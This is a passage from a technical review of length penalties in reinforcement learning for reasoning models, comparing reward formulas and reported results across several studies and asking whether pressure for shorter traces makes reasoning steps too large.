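Both penalties favour the shortest correct answer. On a harder problem where every rollout is three times as long, the relative penalty gives the same rewards as before, but the fixed per-token penalty lowers the rewards for A, B and C to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. C then scores −0.37 and D scores −0.10, so training discourages C, which is correct, more strongly than D, which is wrong.

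The relative penalty has a different drawback in that it doesn't weaken as traces get shorter. If the correct traces shrink to 40, 60 and 80 tokens, their rewards are still 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Under the fixed per-token penalty, they would be 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, so shortening the traces further would add little reward.

Arora and Zanette ran only 100 reinforcement-learning steps on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model then used about 50% fewer tokens than before on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy one percentage point lower, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy.

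The effect of α also depends on the scoring method. If every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO cancels α when it divides by their standard deviation. A penalty of 0.01 then produces the same scores as a penalty of 0.5. This may be one reason *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores instead of GRPO, which it describes as sensitive to length penalties.

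The Chinese company Moonshot used another relative reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025. It adds a weighted length term to the reward for correctness:

length term = 0.5 − (tokens − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) explains that the shortest and longest rollouts in the whole group set the scale. A correct rollout gets the full term, while a wrong one gets it only if it is negative. In the example, A gets +0.17, B −0.17, C −0.5 and D zero. Because the scale includes wrong answers, D changes the terms for A and B, which would be +0.5 and zero without it.

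Penalizing wrong answers for length can also encourage a model to stop reasoning too early. If all four rollouts are wrong, the shortest still gets the best score. A penalty on correct answers alone gives no signal in such a group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of correct-only penalty makes training more stable, but calls the reason an open question. Groups with no correct answers could be part of the reason.

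### Requested lengths and hard limits

A penalty can also teach a model to follow a length that the user requests. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random number between 100 and 4,000. Their first reward, L1-Exact, penalizes any difference from the target:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

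Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, whether the trace is too long or too short. A model that can solve a problem in 500 tokens therefore has to fill the rest if the user asks for 3,000. The second reward, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

reward = 0.0003 × (target − tokens) + 0.5 if correct, and 0 if wrong

The reward can't go below 0 or above 1. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 if it uses 1,000 tokens, 0.5 if it uses 2,000 and 0.2 if it uses 3,000.

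Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it for 700 steps to produce L1-Exact, then for another 120 to produce L1-Max. The average output length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics tests, but off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than a version trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length target, while L1-Max matched that version.

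The trained models also did well with short traces. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests using about 720 tokens per problem, while an ordinary Qwen model averaged 41.0% using 752 tokens.

The South Korean company Naver later used both rewards. It trained its model for about 300 steps with L1-Exact and 100 with L1-Max, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

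A hard limit needs no price at all. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every rollout after L tokens:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

Under a 2,000-token limit, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns the same reward as one of 1,900, so the reward doesn't favor shorter answers once they fit. If no correct attempt at a problem fits, every attempt gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests.

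| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The DeepSeek model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so training on the 2,470 problems could have improved its accuracy and hidden some of the harm from the limit. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy.

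The models still wrote long traces when the token limit allowed it. After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model averaged 5,631 on AIME 2024 when tested with a limit of 32,768. In one published example, the part of the trace spent on understanding the problem shrank from 453 tokens to 166, which suggests that the model restated less rather than taking larger steps.

Some developers use a softer limit. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes one in which a penalty starts at a threshold below the cutoff and increases gradually up to it.

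### Wrong answers and hard problems

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two problems with a fixed price per token. The first comes from comparing each rollout with the average of its whole group. Let p be the share of rollouts that are correct, and let M be the mean length of the correct ones. Before any division by the standard deviation, the score of a correct rollout is

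score = (1 − p) − γ × (tokens − p × M)

In the example with four rollouts, the fraction correct, p, is 0.75 and the mean length of the correct answers, M, is 600 tokens. The formula compares B's length with 450 tokens instead of 600, so it counts B as 150 tokens too long, although B is exactly as long as the average correct answer. If only one rollout in eight were correct, the formula would compare that rollout's length with an eighth of the same length. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline.

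They conclude that dilution makes it hard to tell necessary reasoning from redundancy. But it shifts the scores of all correct rollouts in a group by the same amount, as the rearranged formula shows:

score = (1 − p) × (1 − γ × M) − γ × (tokens − M)

The last part compares a correct rollout with the average correct one, and wrong answers don't affect it. The penalty mainly harms the first part, the credit for being correct, which shrinks by 30% in the example and by 90% when all the rollouts are three times as long. With Arora and Zanette's penalty and α = 0.2, it would shrink by only about 10%, so dilution is mainly a problem for fixed per-token penalties.

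The other problem is that the same penalty doesn't suit every question. Peng and colleagues argue that a penalty weak enough for hard problems does too little to reduce repetition on easy ones, while a stronger penalty makes the model cut reasoning that hard problems need.

Their correction, DDCA, scores correctness and length separately:

score = correctness score − β × length score

The correctness score is a leave-one-out score based on rewards of 1 and 0. The length score is zero for wrong answers. For correct ones it is

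length score = p × (s − mean s of the other correct rollouts)

where s is the sigmoid value from Arora and Zanette's formula. Multiplying by p weakens the penalty on questions that the model usually gets wrong. With β = 0.2, A, B, C and D would score +0.39, +0.33, +0.27 and −1. B, with its average length, gets exactly what it would get with no penalty.

The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged the results over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2025:

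| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Fixed price per token | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

DDCA saved nearly as many tokens as the fixed length penalty and matched the accuracy of models trained without a penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed-penalty models were trained with GRPO and the DDCA models with leave-one-out scores.

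The results also don't quite fit the explanation about difficulty. Compared with training on correct answers only, the fixed penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, by 9 and 10 percentage points, and by only 1.7 and 3.3 points on AIME 2025. The DeepScaleR model's answers on GSM8K had shrunk to 224 tokens, so the penalty was too strong for easy problems rather than too weak.

Two other versions of DDCA test its parts on the DeepSeek model. Removing the factor p lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, which supports easing the penalty on hard problems, although the test has only 30 questions. Comparing lengths across the whole group, including wrong answers, hardly changed accuracy on MATH-500 but increased token use from 3,248 to 3,973. If dilution made the penalty too harsh, the answers should have been shorter.

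### Penalizing parts of a trace

A penalty on total length does not directly indicate which part of a trace to cut. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents SwAP, a method that directs the penalty at text that does little to make the correct answer more likely.

SwAP divides each trace into blocks of about 350 tokens, ending at line breaks, with a maximum of 25 blocks. The researchers call these blocks steps, but one block can contain dozens of operations and written results. After each block, the training program measures how probable the model now finds the correct answer:

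gain of a block = log P(answer | question and trace up to the end of the block) − log P(answer | question and trace before the block)

The program averages these log probabilities over the tokens of the answer. It then compares the length of the rollout with the median length of the correct rollouts in its group. If the rollout is longer, the total penalty is

P = λ × (tokens − median) / median

and each block gets a share in proportion to exp(−gain / τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. In an invented case with λ = 1 and τ = 1, a correct rollout has 1,400 tokens and the median is 1,000, so P is 0.4. If its four blocks have gains of 0, 2, 0 and 0.5, their penalties are about 0.15, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.09.

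Blocks also earn a reward for raising the answer's probability above its previous best. Every token gets credit for its own block and all later ones. The credit from later blocks matters because an early result may not make the answer more likely until later work builds on it. In the earlier four-operation chain, writing 14 may not raise the probability of 21 if the model can't do the other three operations internally. Without credit from later blocks, SwAP could penalize such results as if they were repetition.

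SwAP cut the average trace of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 64.3% on five mathematics tests, and accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Other versions of the method show where these gains came from:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole trace, no block rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Block rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
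| Block rewards, penalty spread evenly over blocks | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SwAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Training without a length penalty produced most of the accuracy gain and cut length by 41%. Part of that reduction may come from the 12,000-token cap on training rollouts, since the original model averaged more than that on AIME. Directing the penalty at low-gain blocks saved another 25% of tokens compared with spreading it evenly, with no change in accuracy. This is good evidence that the method identifies unnecessary text.

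SwAP doesn't measure what happens inside a block, so its results are not evidence about step size. Smaller blocks would give a finer measurement, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6% with blocks of 150 tokens.

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, count paragraphs instead. Their method, Step Pruner, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, treats every paragraph as a step:

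reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.01 × (paragraphs − fewest paragraphs in any correct rollout)

A wrong answer with fewer paragraphs than that minimum gets no bonus, and training skips groups with no correct answer. On MATH-500, the method cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses from 4,053 tokens to 1,353, while accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.0%. On AIME 2024, it shortened responses by 70%, and the model got one fewer of the 30 questions right.

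Early in training, the number of paragraphs fell and responses got shorter, mostly because the model removed redundant text. Later, the paragraphs grew while the total length stayed about the same, because the model had started to put several steps into one paragraph. This lowers the paragraph count without saving tokens, so the researchers stopped training when responses stopped getting shorter. A stronger penalty of 0.1 per paragraph made the merging start earlier and left the final responses longer.

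This merging differs from an increase in g because the model still writes both results when "5 + 9 = 14" and "14 × 3 = 19" move into the same paragraph. The steady token count suggests that much of the merging was a change in layout.

To justify counting paragraphs, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 count the reasoning steps in 2,000 responses. Its counts had a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs. But the researchers told Gemini in the prompt that blank lines separate paragraphs and that it should count even short ones, which probably raised the correlation.

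A token penalty, tested as an alternative to Step Pruner, reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 64.2%. It deducted 0.001 per token, compared with Step Pruner's 0.01 per paragraph, so it penalized any paragraph of more than ten tokens more heavily. The result therefore reflects a much stronger penalty as well as a different unit.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, count words that often mark a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A trace with k − 1 of these words has k steps. For a correct answer, the method multiplies the reward for correctness by

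1 − 0.5 × tanh((k − μ) / μ)

Here μ is the mean of k among the correct rollouts, and tanh keeps the adjustment between −0.5 and +0.5. If the mean is six steps, a correct trace with three gets a factor of 1.23 and one with twelve gets 0.62.

During training, the method also cuts some rollouts short. Whenever the model writes one of the marker words, the program prompts it for a final answer. If the model's confidence in that answer is above 0.95, the rollout ends, and otherwise it continues. The model thus trains on examples of stopping as soon as its confidence is high, and later has to stop without this check.

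Chen and colleagues compared Step-GRPO with a penalty like Kimi k1.5's, using Qwen3-8B. Across six tests, Step-GRPO used 32% fewer tokens than the original model, and accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1%. The Kimi-style penalty used 47% fewer, but accuracy fell to 78.4%. On AIME 2025, Step-GRPO scored 73.3% and the Kimi-style penalty scored 60.0%, a difference of four questions. Step-GRPO's lead may therefore be partly due to chance, and partly to cutting fewer tokens. Step-GRPO also lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.1% to 56.1%.

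Stopping rollouts early seems to improve accuracy more than it shortens responses. Without it, average accuracy on three of the tests fell from 76.5% to 74.1%, and the model used slightly fewer tokens. Without the reward for fewer steps, accuracy fell only to 75.3%, but token use rose by 15%.

### What a model can do to reduce each penalty

| Method | What the penalty counts | How a model can lower it |
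|---|---|---|
| Token prices and limits | Tokens | Cut repetition, use fewer words, or merge operations |
| SwAP | Tokens above the median, mainly in blocks with low gain | Drop those blocks or shorten the trace in other ways |
| Step Pruner | Paragraphs | Write fewer paragraphs or remove the blank lines between them |
| Step-GRPO | Words such as "Wait" | Check less often, stop sooner, or check without those words |

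Only some of these changes make steps larger. Under a token penalty, the saving from merging operations depends on how the model writes the merged step. Composed steps save only two of the 20 symbols in the four-operation chain, so they barely lower the penalty. The implicit trace has 10 symbols at g = 2 and 5 at g = 4. A token penalty therefore favours leaving operations out over writing them without their results.

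The bare list "14, 19, 15, 21" is also short, at seven symbols including commas, and it keeps g at 1. Once a model writes this way, dropping one result saves only about two tokens, which adds about 0.001 to the reward at a fixed penalty of 0.0005 per token. Merging two steps then raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than about 0.1 percentage points. If each step is a sentence of 30 tokens, merging two steps can raise the expected reward even if it lowers that chance by up to about 1.5 percentage points.

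Under a relative penalty, each extra token lowers the reward more as traces get shorter. When the correct rollouts have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, one extra token lowers the reward of an average-length rollout by about 0.0003. When they have 40, 60 and 80, it lowers the reward by about 0.003. At these shorter lengths, dropping a two-token result can raise the average reward even if it lowers accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. A relative penalty is therefore more likely to keep pushing a model towards larger steps after the model has removed the repetition.

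Paragraph penalties create less of this pressure, because deleting a blank line lowers the penalty by 0.01 with little risk of a wrong answer. Step-GRPO's count doesn't change when a model merges calculations. But its early stopping could make the last step coarser if the model can give the answer before writing out the remaining operations.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Several technical reports from 2026 describe penalties on tokens, often tied to a setting that lets users choose the model's effort level.

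*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort setting that changes how much reward the model loses per token during reinforcement learning. This penalty is highest at the lowest effort level and falls exponentially as effort rises. One parameter sets the penalty's overall strength, and another sets how quickly it falls. There is no hard token budget, and the total penalty is capped, so tokens beyond a certain length add nothing to it. Under a simplified model in the report, the length that earns the most reward rises linearly with the effort setting.

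The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also combines an effort setting with a length penalty, which here is linear. Of two equally correct solutions, the shorter one gets a higher reward. At an effort setting of 512, the model solved 35% of problems on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, when training was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. The developers found that reinforcement learning improved performance for a given number of tokens and let the model benefit from larger token budgets.

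*FrogNano* (2026), a report on a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, gives its formula in full. A successful run earns 1 if it uses no more than N tokens, and beyond that

reward = 1 − α × ln(tokens / N)

Each doubling of length adds about 0.69 × α to the penalty, so each extra token adds less as a run gets longer. Length includes reasoning, other written text and the commands the agent sends to its tools, but not what the tools return. A run that solves the task but hits a limit on tokens, turns or time scores 0.5.

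The developers also drop every group in which all runs succeed or all fail, judging by the task reward before the length penalty is applied, so the penalty acts only in groups with mixed results. This avoids the groups in which GRPO would cancel the strength of the penalty, but it also leaves the agent with no pressure to be brief on tasks it always solves.

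## Whether pressure for shorter traces makes steps too large

Strong length penalties can push a model into steps that it can't compute reliably. The best evidence comes from small models. Accuracy falls most on hard problems and when the penalty also applies to wrong answers. But reasoning models with long traces can often shorten them by half or more with little loss of accuracy. Few experiments count operations or written results, so it is usually unclear whether accuracy drops because the steps are larger or because the model has stopped doing something else.

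### How to tell that a step is too large

A step is too large if the model gets it wrong more often than it would make a mistake anywhere in the smaller steps that could replace it. Suppose a model gets (5 + 9) × 3 = 19 (mod 23) right 90% of the time when it does the calculation in one step. If it writes 14 first, it gets each of the two results right 99% of the time, so it reaches 19 98% of the time. Merging the two operations then lowers accuracy by eight percentage points.

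To blame a length penalty for such a loss, an experimenter would need to find three things:

- The penalized model writes fewer results for the same operations.
- The merged steps fail more often than the separate steps did.
- Most of the errors disappear when the model has to write the missing results again.

The model should work out the restored results itself. An experimenter who supplies the 14 has also done the addition.

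Lower accuracy alone is much weaker evidence that steps are too large, because a shorter trace may contain less checking or less search. Suppose a model slips on 5% of problems and corrects four out of five of those slips when it checks its work. If it stops checking, its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, even though its steps are the same size. A model may also fail a competition problem because it now tries one approach instead of three.

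### How much models can do without writing

In the largest models, single-pass capacity has grown quickly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested models on math problems that they had to answer immediately. A model's time horizon is the time a typical AIME qualifier would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times.

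Greenblatt used 907 problems, mostly from school competitions. Better-known collections were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of their problems right without a trace, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. This suggests it had memorized many of the answers. On the 907 problems, it got 45% right without a trace and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

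Meaningless text also helped: Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 appeared between the problem and the answer. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and repetitions of the problem had similar effects. Like pause tokens, these filler tokens add positions but no serial depth. A trace could therefore help partly through its length, at least in models that can use filler. A test of whether a step is too large should therefore compare restoring the omitted result with adding the same number of filler tokens.

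GPT-6 Astra does far better than Opus 4.5 without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that it got 77% of Greenblatt's problems right this way, and that 500 filler tokens added another 12 percentage points. Its time horizon across 31 short-answer tests is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten tests in the wider suite of 37. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with much longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Astra also uses looping, which Forkast calls recurrent depth, so its results do not measure one pass through a fixed stack of layers.

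The largest safe step is much smaller than the horizon at 50% reliability. Ten steps that each succeed half the time would produce a correct trace about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% reliability, Astra's estimated horizon is only about 1 to 1.5 minutes, with or without the imaginary tests. Even at 80% per step, a ten-step trace would succeed only 11% of the time.

Most experiments with length penalties use much smaller models. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), Xie, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K-style word problems. The model got 53.5% right after training on full solutions and 21.2% after training on answers alone. Qwen3-4B got 82.2% and 38.4%. These models can't do most of the steps of a school word problem in one pass, although they may be able to merge two of the easier ones.

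Models also seem to compute most results shortly before they write them. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict later parts of a trace from a model's hidden states. On tasks that combine many small operations, such as deciding whether a digit appears an even number of times, the probes predicted the final answer reliably only near the end of the trace. Earlier signals were vague, and less accurate than the model's own answers when made to respond without a trace. So a model can do more in one pass than it normally does while writing, but its hidden states don't usually contain the answer before the written work is done.

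The trace matters less on some questions. Xu, Yu and colleagues used early signals of the answer to skip it on 16% of questions in a common-sense test and 12% in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### A collapse in a small model

An appendix by Xie and colleagues describes what a high price per token can do. They started with Llama-3.2-1B after it had learned to write short worked solutions, and trained it with GRPO on this reward:

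reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × tokens

The cost applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones. The last column estimates the average reward from the test results.

| Test | Training steps | Tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| GSM8K | 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| GSM8K | 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 0 | 97.3 | 15.3% | −0.334 |
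| GSM-Hard (larger numbers) | 50 | 39.5 | 8.1% | −0.117 |
| MultiArith (easier problems) | 0 | 41.3 | 97.8% | 0.772 |
| MultiArith (easier problems) | 30 | 27.7 | 92.2% | 0.784 |
| MultiArith (easier problems) | 50 | 17.7 | 83.9% | 0.751 |

On GSM8K, the model got a third fewer answers right but still received more reward. A model with no trace and 21.2% accuracy would receive about 0.21, roughly the same as this model received with 29 tokens. The reward therefore gave the model hardly any incentive to keep writing out its reasoning.

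Less checking is unlikely to explain the fall, because a 78-token solution has little room for checks or second attempts. The penalized model could have kept its results and still written short traces by dropping the surrounding words. When Xie and colleagues trained a Llama model on solutions written as bare equations, it got 52.8% of GSM8K right with only 25 tokens per trace. The penalized model ended with longer traces than these and far lower accuracy.

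The model probably dropped some of the results. However, Xie and colleagues did not count steps in this experiment, and the training may have harmed the model in other ways, for example by making it stop before the last calculation.

Another of their experiments resembles a test of restored results. They trained a compressor that turns a few neighbouring tokens into a single vector, which the model takes as input in place of the text. When they compressed random stretches of two to five tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they kept all the numbers as text and compressed only the tokens between them, accuracy was 51.8%.

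Keeping the numbers as text clearly mattered, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size. A vector may be a poor place to store an exact number, whether or not the model can compute it. The version with written numbers was also compressed less on this test, to about 80% of the original length, compared with about 30% for random compression.

### Checking by paragraph instead of by word

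An experiment on Qwen3-4B from early 2026 comes closer to meeting all three conditions. The researchers trained the model on mathematics problems for 100 steps, using Arora and Zanette's relative penalty with α = 0.4. They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many mistakes the text contained.

The original model nearly always checked the text word by word, and got the answer right 94% of the time. The penalized model got it right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked the text one paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. When the researchers asked it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

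If checking one word counts as one operation, judging a whole paragraph at once merges dozens of operations into one step. The model chose this method at the start of its trace, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. The result also suggests that the model could still take small steps and had only become less likely to take them.

The evidence is thin, though. With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and half of the penalized model's errors is only eight cases. The researchers compared the penalized model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so the extra mathematics training could have contributed to the difference. They reported that the old method came back, but not how far accuracy recovered.

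Failures on a programming test in the same study had a different cause. The task was to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return all of the code. After further training with a stronger penalty, the model often made the change correctly but failed the test because it didn't copy out the rest of the class. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one also needed editing, the model's accuracy fully recovered. The model could still do the work and had left out only the copying, so its steps had not become too large.

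### Hard problems and sustained pressure

Length penalties tend to reduce accuracy most on problems that need long traces. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a uniform penalty cut a solution from 258 tokens to 28. The short version skipped necessary steps and reached a wrong answer. On MATH-500, a model trained without their safeguards solved 96% of the easiest problems but only 7% of the hardest.

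PACE adds two safeguards. At first, each rollout begins with up to 512 tokens from a short correct solution by the original model, and this protected beginning shrinks to nothing over 100 training steps. The method also weakens the penalty on hard questions:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (1 − cos(πp / 2)) × (tokens − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Here p is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct. The longest rollout loses a full point if all of them are correct, 0.29 if half are, and 0.08 if a quarter are.

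The researchers then removed each safeguard separately from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 93.1% | 1,390 | 39.4% | 5,849 |
| Without the protected beginning | 90.2% | 1,351 | 32.5% | 4,887 |
| Without the adjustment for difficulty | 80.2% | 1,414 | 31.6% | 6,538 |

On MATH-500, all three models wrote about 1,400 tokens, but their accuracy differed by up to 13 points. On AIME 2025, the model without the difficulty adjustment wrote more tokens than the PACE model but solved fewer problems. A shortage of tokens can't explain these losses.

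Feng and colleagues think the weaker models skipped essential reasoning. That may be part of why they were weaker, but the gradients also exploded in both of these runs, and unstable training can damage a model in many ways.

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of a length penalty changes during training by measuring the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts. The correlation was negative at first, meaning that shorter attempts were more often correct, but it moved towards zero as training continued. They conclude that a penalty first removes redundant text and then begins to remove useful reasoning. Stronger penalties shortened traces faster and lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

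The 8,192-token cap on training rollouts may account for some of this pattern. At the start of training, the cap would make long attempts look worse than they are, and this effect would fade as traces got shorter.

The paper's method, ICR, uses ordinary GRPO but gives extra weight to the shortest correct rollout in each group, with no length penalty. The table compares it with GRPO alone and with a length penalty like Kimi k1.5's. Accuracy and token counts are averages over seven mathematics tests.

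| Model | Training | Tokens | Average | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO alone | 5,689 | 69.5% | 61.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Kimi-style penalty | 2,993 | 60.3% | 43.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | ICR | 4,716 | 71.3% | 67.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO alone | 5,998 | 70.6% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kimi-style penalty | 3,967 | 64.4% | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | ICR | 5,133 | 71.7% | 67.5% | 96.1% |
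| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO alone | 7,384 | 60.6% | 47.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Kimi-style penalty | 5,792 | 60.6% | 46.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ICR | 6,448 | 61.7% | 50.5% | 92.5% |

With the Kimi-style penalty, Qwen3-4B lost 18 points on AIME 2024 and less than 3 on GSM8K. This is consistent with hard problems needing more written work, but that work could just as easily be trying several approaches as taking small steps. The penalized model still used 437 tokens on GSM8K, many times more than it takes to write out every equation. On AIME it used 4,444, which left room for many intermediate results. The drop on AIME therefore seems more likely to come from having less room to try several approaches than from merging arithmetic steps.

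The DeepSeek model lost almost nothing on average from the same penalty. It also shortened its traces by only 22%, compared with 47% for Qwen3-4B.

### Large cuts with little loss

With its safeguards, PACE shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output by 55.7% on four mathematics tests, while average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made even larger cuts by splitting training into two stages. In the first, the model learns only from correct rollouts, with more weight on shorter ones. The second stage mainly rewards correct answers, with a small penalty for very long ones, and uses more random sampling so that the model tries a wider range of solutions.

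This reduced the traces of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to between 21% and 29% of their original length across six mathematics tests, while average accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained two points with similar cuts. As with ThinkPrune, gains from the training itself may hide some of the harm from shortening.

These models started with long traces, so there was a lot of text to cut. On the MATH test, compression took the larger model from 4,181 tokens to 1,078. That is still nearly twice the 567 tokens written by an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, which works through the problem once without a long reasoning trace.

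Penalties remove backtracking, among other things. Arora and Zanette found that the average number of backtracks per answer on MATH-500 fell from 19.1 to 6.4. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with the same penalty counted the word "wait" and found that it also became rarer per token, so backtracking fell faster than length. In their training data, the longest correct rollout for a problem typically used "wait" more often per token than the shortest. Qwen3-4B's scores on AIME 2025 stayed about the same during this training, but they came from one attempt per problem at each checkpoint, which could hide a loss of several points.

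For PACE, Feng and colleagues had another model label each part of the traces on AIME. The share of text that advanced the solution rose from 61.5% to 72.5%, while reflection fell from 18.5% to 13.6% and verification from 14.0% to 9.8%. They conclude that the traces got shorter mainly because they contained less hesitation and self-correction.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the traces also got shorter overall, with output on the two AIME tests falling by 55%. If the labels measure amounts of text and the first set describes traces of the original length, text that advanced the solution fell from 61.5% to 33% of the original trace length. Reflection and verification each shrank by about two thirds, but about half of the text removed was text that advanced the solution. Some of it may have been wordy explanation or work on approaches that failed, but the labels can't rule out that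 some was intermediate results.

A related experiment by Xie and colleagues measured how much text a model compresses at a time. They trained a Llama model that could write an ordinary token or use one vector in place of two or three tokens. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model used ordinary tokens for 83% of its reasoning positions. When it was also rewarded for using vectors, that share fell to 33%, the model used about half as many positions in total, and its accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same (77.1% against 77.3%).

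During that training, the share of positions that replaced three tokens fell from 40% to 9%, while the share that replaced two grew from 34% to 58%. The model adapted to the pressure by compressing often but in small pieces. This suggests that a model can learn to avoid pieces that are too large when its reward depends enough on being right. It isn't evidence about single-pass capacity, because the vectors carry information from one pass to the next.

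### When merging raises the reward

Whether the reward depends enough on being right comes down to a simple comparison. Let a be the model's accuracy, T the average length of its traces and λ the price per token. If every answer pays for its length, then

average reward = a − λ × T

Merging operations raises the average reward when

λ × tokens saved > accuracy lost

In the Llama experiment, the length penalty λ was 0.005 per token. The model used 49 fewer tokens on GSM8K, which added 0.245 to the reward. Its accuracy fell by 0.183, so the reward still rose overall. If λ had been below about 0.0037, the same change would have lowered the reward.

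If only correct answers pay for their length, the average is instead

average reward = a × (1 − λ × T)

provided that correct answers are about as long as wrong ones. The same traces then rank in the opposite order:

| Training steps | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Reward if all answers pay | Reward if only correct answers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 | 0.328 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 | 0.316 |
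| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 | 0.304 |

With the second reward, the collapse would have lowered the model's score at each stage. A wrong answer earns nothing, so brevity helps only when the answer is right. Xie and colleagues used this kind of reward for their main method, with twice the penalty per token. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.5% and trace length hardly changed. However, that model started with shorter traces because it had already learned to compress part of its reasoning into vectors.

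The difference between the two rewards is greatest on hard problems. A merged step matters only if the rest of the trace is right. Let F be the chance of that, and let d be the extra chance that the merged step fails. The accuracy lost is F × d, so when all answers pay, merging raises the reward if

d < λ × tokens saved / F

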